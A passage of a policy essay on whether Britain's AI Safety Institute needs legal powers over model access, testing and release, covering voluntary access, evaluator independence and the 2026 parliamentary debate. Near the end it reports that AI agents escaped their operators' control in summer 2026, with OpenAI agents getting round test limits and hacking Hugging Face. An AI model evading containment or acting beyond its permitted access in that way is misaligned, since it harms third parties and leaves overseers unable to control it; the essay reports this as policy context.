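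Privacy is a harder problem, because people tell chatbots about their health, families and work. Researchers can study conversations that users agree to share, or use methods that hide users' identities. Volunteers may not be typical, though, since people with embarrassing or criminal purposes are unlikely to take part. Officials can still learn a lot from totals, such as how much each industry uses a model, without reading anyone's conversations.

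Companies may object even to sharing totals, which could show competitors where to find new customers. They could report to the government in confidence, but Stein and colleagues noted that full confidentiality can create conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. As a reasonable compromise, the government could publish combined figures and keep each company's data secret. The Office for National Statistics already receives combined data from payment companies and has legal powers to require information from businesses.

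Monitoring is least useful against harm that no one can undo. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the first incident report would come too late. Jones told Frazier he hoped that evidence linking test results to real harm would emerge long before a mass-casualty event. That is plausible for cyber attacks, which are common enough that people can learn from small ones before a large one happens. But biological attacks are so rare that there may be few smaller cases to learn from.

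Developers could help by telling the government about near misses, such as users trying to get instructions for making a pathogen. The Ada Lovelace Institute paper cites a survey in which 96% of 51 experts agreed that leading developers should report safety incidents and near misses to the state. But when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, people can run it on their own computers, and the developer cannot see what they do or take the model back. To prevent irreversible harm from such a model, a government has to rely mainly on what it can learn before release.

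## Should the institute have legal powers over access and release?

AISI has no legal right to see a model and no power to stop its release. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that AISI needed both. A right of access and a power to act on a serious fault are easy to justify. Requiring every model to pass a test before release is much harder to justify, because of the limits Jones described on what tests can prove.

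### What voluntary access has delivered

The Bletchley arrangement started badly. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their newest models. Similar reporting by Politico worried the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, according to Computer Weekly. Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* records that the committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models.

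Three months later, Jones could name only one participant, Anthropic, which had shared Claude 3.5 with the British and American institutes. He thought the American institute was mainly responsible for getting access, using the US government's influence, while the British institute supplied much of the technical skill.

Access has improved since then. In an April parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said AISI had tested more than 30 models. That total is hard to interpret, because AISI also tests models that are already on sale and the minister gave no count of refusals. But AISI did get to test Anthropic's Mythos, which the public could not use. The arrangement can still fail, though, as it did for 17 days in autumn 2026, when AISI could not get early access.

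Even a cooperative company may not show AISI very much. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2024 that access usually meant sending prompts to a model through an interface, with no view of its training data. Testers working this way see only how the model responds to the prompts they thought of. The training data could show whether it included the test questions or a lot of material about dangerous viruses. The developer's documents could show what its staff had found and changed afterwards. Documents would probably be more useful for most purposes, since training data is too large for anyone to read and doesn't directly reveal what a model has learned to do.

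### Why a company might hold back

Jones gave Frazier two reasons why a company might refuse access, the first of which was security. Thorough testing may require extensive access, and much of the value of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic lies in its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Jones said a leak of GPT-4's weights would be "a real, real hit" to OpenAI, whereas Meta was publishing its weights anyway. He considered these concerns legitimate. They apply less when AISI tests through an interface, because the weights stay on the developer's computers. A law that compelled deeper access would need to specify where officials could inspect the material and how they would protect it.

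His second reason was competition. Suppose two companies sell models with the same faults, and AISI publishes what it finds. Being tested is worth 1 point to a company, because it learns what to fix. But if only one company submits its model, customers see only that company's faults, and it loses business worth 3 points to its rival. Jones gave no figures, but these invented ones follow his reasoning. The first company's result depends on what both companies do:

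| First company's choice | If the rival submits | If the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Submit | +1 | −2 |
| Hold back | +3 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the first company does better by holding back. The rival faces the same choice, so both hold back and gain nothing, although each would have gained 1 point if both had submitted. A law that makes everyone take part solves the problem.

This argument explains the refusals of 2024 better than the cooperation that followed. It depends on customers finding out about the faults, but AISI publishes only some of its results. If it reports most findings privately, a company that submits alone loses little business. In the example, once that loss falls below 1 point, each company does better by submitting, whatever its rival does. Companies may also want the credit for being tested, as Anthropic did when it announced that it had shared Claude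 3.5. Naming the companies that refuse would give companies another reason to submit.

Confidentiality can get companies to take part without compulsion, but it means the public learns less about which models have serious faults. A law would allow AISI to publish more without driving companies away from testing, as long as they still wanted to sell in Britain.

Jones also mentioned news reports of confusion on both sides. Companies did not know how much they were supposed to share or whether they had to change anything when AISI showed them a bad result. Legislation could answer both questions, although clear written guidance might do almost as well.

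### What the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed

The proposals in "Safety first?" are the Ada Lovelace Institute's, not Jones's. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* attributes its criticism of testing to Davies, Strait and Birtwistle.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the law to make companies give AISI and other regulators access to their models, training data and documentation, estimates of energy and water use, and information about labour practices. It also wanted these bodies to be able to block a model or product that appeared too unsafe, set conditions such as further testing, and remove unsafe products from the market. It gave the example of voice cloning, which it said was already enabling widespread fraud.

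Alongside these powers, it proposed changing AISI's work to include helping sectoral regulators develop tests of products in particular settings, perhaps starting with tools the government was piloting for its own use. Ministers accept part of this argument. Narayan's April answer says most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that the government has committed to strengthening regulators' capabilities.

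Relying only on sectoral regulators also has problems. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them, which leaves some people without redress. It also found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Organisations such as hospitals and employers can't repair the underlying model, although they can control how their staff use the product.

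The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and thought regulating AI might cost more because of the skills and computing power it requires. AISI's current budget of £66 million a year pays for research and testing, but not for the inspectors and lawyers that enforcement would need. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested fees or levies on industry, which already help fund regulation in medicine and finance.

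### Outside evaluators

AISI could not do all this testing itself, but the certified evaluators Jones wanted could share the work. Certification would let an authority check evaluators' competence before anyone relied on their findings. Jones expected the EU to rely partly on reputable outside firms, much as companies rely on financial auditors. Few people had the necessary skills in 2024, but he thought the shortage would ease as government institutes trained junior staff, some of whom might later start evaluation firms.

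Certification does not make an evaluator independent. Jones warned that some of the old problems would remain if companies chose their own evaluators, even with more transparency. A levy could also help here. Companies would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign the evaluators and decide what they could publish.

At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November 2026, the MP Liam Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Some of the redactions may protect real secrets, but readers cannot tell which.

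The United States is trying outside auditing without a law. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in December. The accord will show whether companies can recruit auditors quickly, but they are free to withdraw from it.

### Approving models with tests that cannot prove safety

The Ada Lovelace Institute based its case for approval powers on a comparison with medicines. A drug company must meet a regulator's standards for quality, safety and effectiveness. The company may help decide what a clinical trial measures, but the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared AISI's position to testing drugs against the manufacturer's own standards with no power to refuse approval, and concluded that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval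 powers underpinned by statute".

The comparison with drug regulation is more persuasive about who should decide than about whether they would have enough evidence to decide well. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself pointed out that regulators know fairly well how people will use a drug, but not how they will use a foundation model. Jones did not think testing was ready to support such decisions. A regulator required to certify each model would have to trust unreliable passing results or approve almost nothing.

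The Ada Lovelace Institute expected approval powers to push AI testing toward the public interest, because similar powers give regulators in other industries the leverage to set standards. That is plausible, since companies would spend more on good evidence if their sales depended on it. But the regulator would be making decisions for years before the science was good enough to support them.

Much of the difficulty disappears if the powers are separated:

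- **Access** needs no test result at all. Its purpose is to find out what a model can do, and weak tests are an argument for more of it.
- **Investigation** needs only a reasonable suspicion, which an imperfect test or a complaint can supply.
- **Withdrawal** needs evidence that a product is causing serious harm or has a dangerous fault. A failed test can supply it.
- **Blocking a release** is harder. An official needs a bad result and a reason to think that the harm would be serious enough to outweigh the cost of delay.
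- **Approval of every model** needs tests whose passes are reliable, and these do not exist for general-purpose models.

Whether AISI should be able to block a release is the hardest question here. Suppose it finds that a model gives novices step-by-step help with a dangerous pathogen, and that the model's safeguards are easy to get round. It would be strange if the government could only ask the company to wait. A short, renewable delay while the company fixes the fault would be easier to defend than a permanent ban, particularly if the company could appeal.

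Mistaken delays can also do harm. Smith (2026) pointed out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that OpenAI's tools had helped find a security flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. Keeping a model from the people who defend computer systems could leave such flaws unfixed for longer.

The EU's AI Act includes some of these powers but doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Jones thought in 2024 that the EU was the furthest along in regulating AI evaluations. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model, demand access to it and, if necessary, have it restricted or recalled.

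### The case against compulsion

Opponents of a new law worry most that AISI could lose the access to models it already has. On 6 December 2026 Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that the danger of a legal step was that Britain might have "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, also cited a Guardian report that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created.

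AISI has earned some of that access through the quality of its work. ICFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* reports that some companies said they chose to work with AISI because it did the best work. This is anecdotal, but it fits Jones's account of a British team whose skill made up for its government's limited influence. Companies may also speak more openly to scientists than to officials who could use their answers against them.

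The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes making AISI a regulator, which it says would threaten AISI's status as a trusted, independent technical body, but supports a narrow, flexible bill on the safety of frontier AI. Parliament could follow this advice and create legal powers by giving them to a separate regulator, with AISI as its technical adviser. Even then, companies might be more guarded with AISI if its findings could lead to enforcement.

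Jurisdiction is another obstacle, because most leading developers are based in the United States or China. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested making access a condition of operating in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. This could work for a company that wants British customers, but it would not cover models that the company keeps for its own use or sells only elsewhere, and it would do little about models that anyone can download from abroad. AISI could test Mythos only because Anthropic agreed. A legal right of access would therefore work best as a minimum, with voluntary cooperation continuing beyond it.

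How likely companies are to leave is uncertain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Smith treats this as evidence that regulation is already slowing access. But Britain had no law on frontier AI, and companies released about nine in ten models in the EU without such a delay, despite the AI Act. The figures suggest that a British law would cause some delays but not a general withdrawal. They are weaker evidence about early access for AISI, which companies can reduce without delaying a public release.

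### The debate in 2026

The argument became more urgent after AI agents escaped their operators' control in the summer. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about OpenAI agents that had got round their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Three days later, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported agents taking consequential actions their operators had not intended.

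OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while they were still being tested, so powers over release would not have stopped them. This is a gap in the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 proposals, which concentrated on access and on what reaches the market. Regulators may also need to know how companies use and contain their models before release.

The government avoided committing itself. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he said at the Labour Party conference that month that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the infrastructure to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.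 John Buyers, a lawyer, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the legal position and that Britain had "nothing framed specifically at frontier models". Even if such a ban existed, it would not cover foreign models that people use in Britain.

Ministers have nevertheless sought some relevant powers through a cyber security bill. In August they proposed a power to order companies in critical sectors, on national security grounds, to stop using a supplier, according to Martin (2026) in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. This could work as a partial withdrawal, removing a risky product from hospitals or power stations while leaving it on sale to everyone else.

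An amendment tabled on 19 October went further. According to Smith, who opposes it, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. It could apply to a developer if an energy company or data centre used the developer's model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose of understanding AI cyber incidents and preventing repeats, with the details left to later legislation and consultation. Even on Smith's reading, the clause would give powers to the government without making AISI a regulator.

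The fullest parliamentary case for legislation came on 18 November, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs praised AISI's "invaluable work" but concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. They identified ten gaps in British law and policy. These included the lack of:

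- agreed limits on acceptable risk
- a legal right of access to models
- independent checks on companies' safety claims
- evidence of safety before release
- controls on how companies use models internally
- a power to restrict or stop deployment

Several of these match what the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted in 2024, though that is not evidence that Jones or his colleagues influenced the committee. The MPs also wrote that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks to accept. Better science cannot answer that question, and if the government set no limits on acceptable risk, a regulator with the power to block models would have to invent them case by case.

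The committee did not think any one measure would be enough. It suggested that Britain might need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, as well as digital rights, rules for known risks, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A duty to prevent harm would avoid some of the problems with approval, since the developer would remain responsible even if its model had passed every test.

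Governments usually have two months to reply to a committee's report, so a formal response may not come until January 2027. Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November, when he set out four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification and use for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies, which could let them examine sensitive material without taking it away. Byrne, who chairs the committee, welcomed these as similar to the committee's own principles, but Burnham's principles do not oblige companies to do anything.

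Six days later Reynolds rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He said no single country could pass such a law, and Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quoted him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Constantin notes that the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had just called for testing before release to become the norm, and that Byrne thinks Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds's position is compatible with Burnham's principles if companies accept verification voluntarily, but it is harder to reconcile with the October amendment, which Smith says would let the government require developers to test their models.
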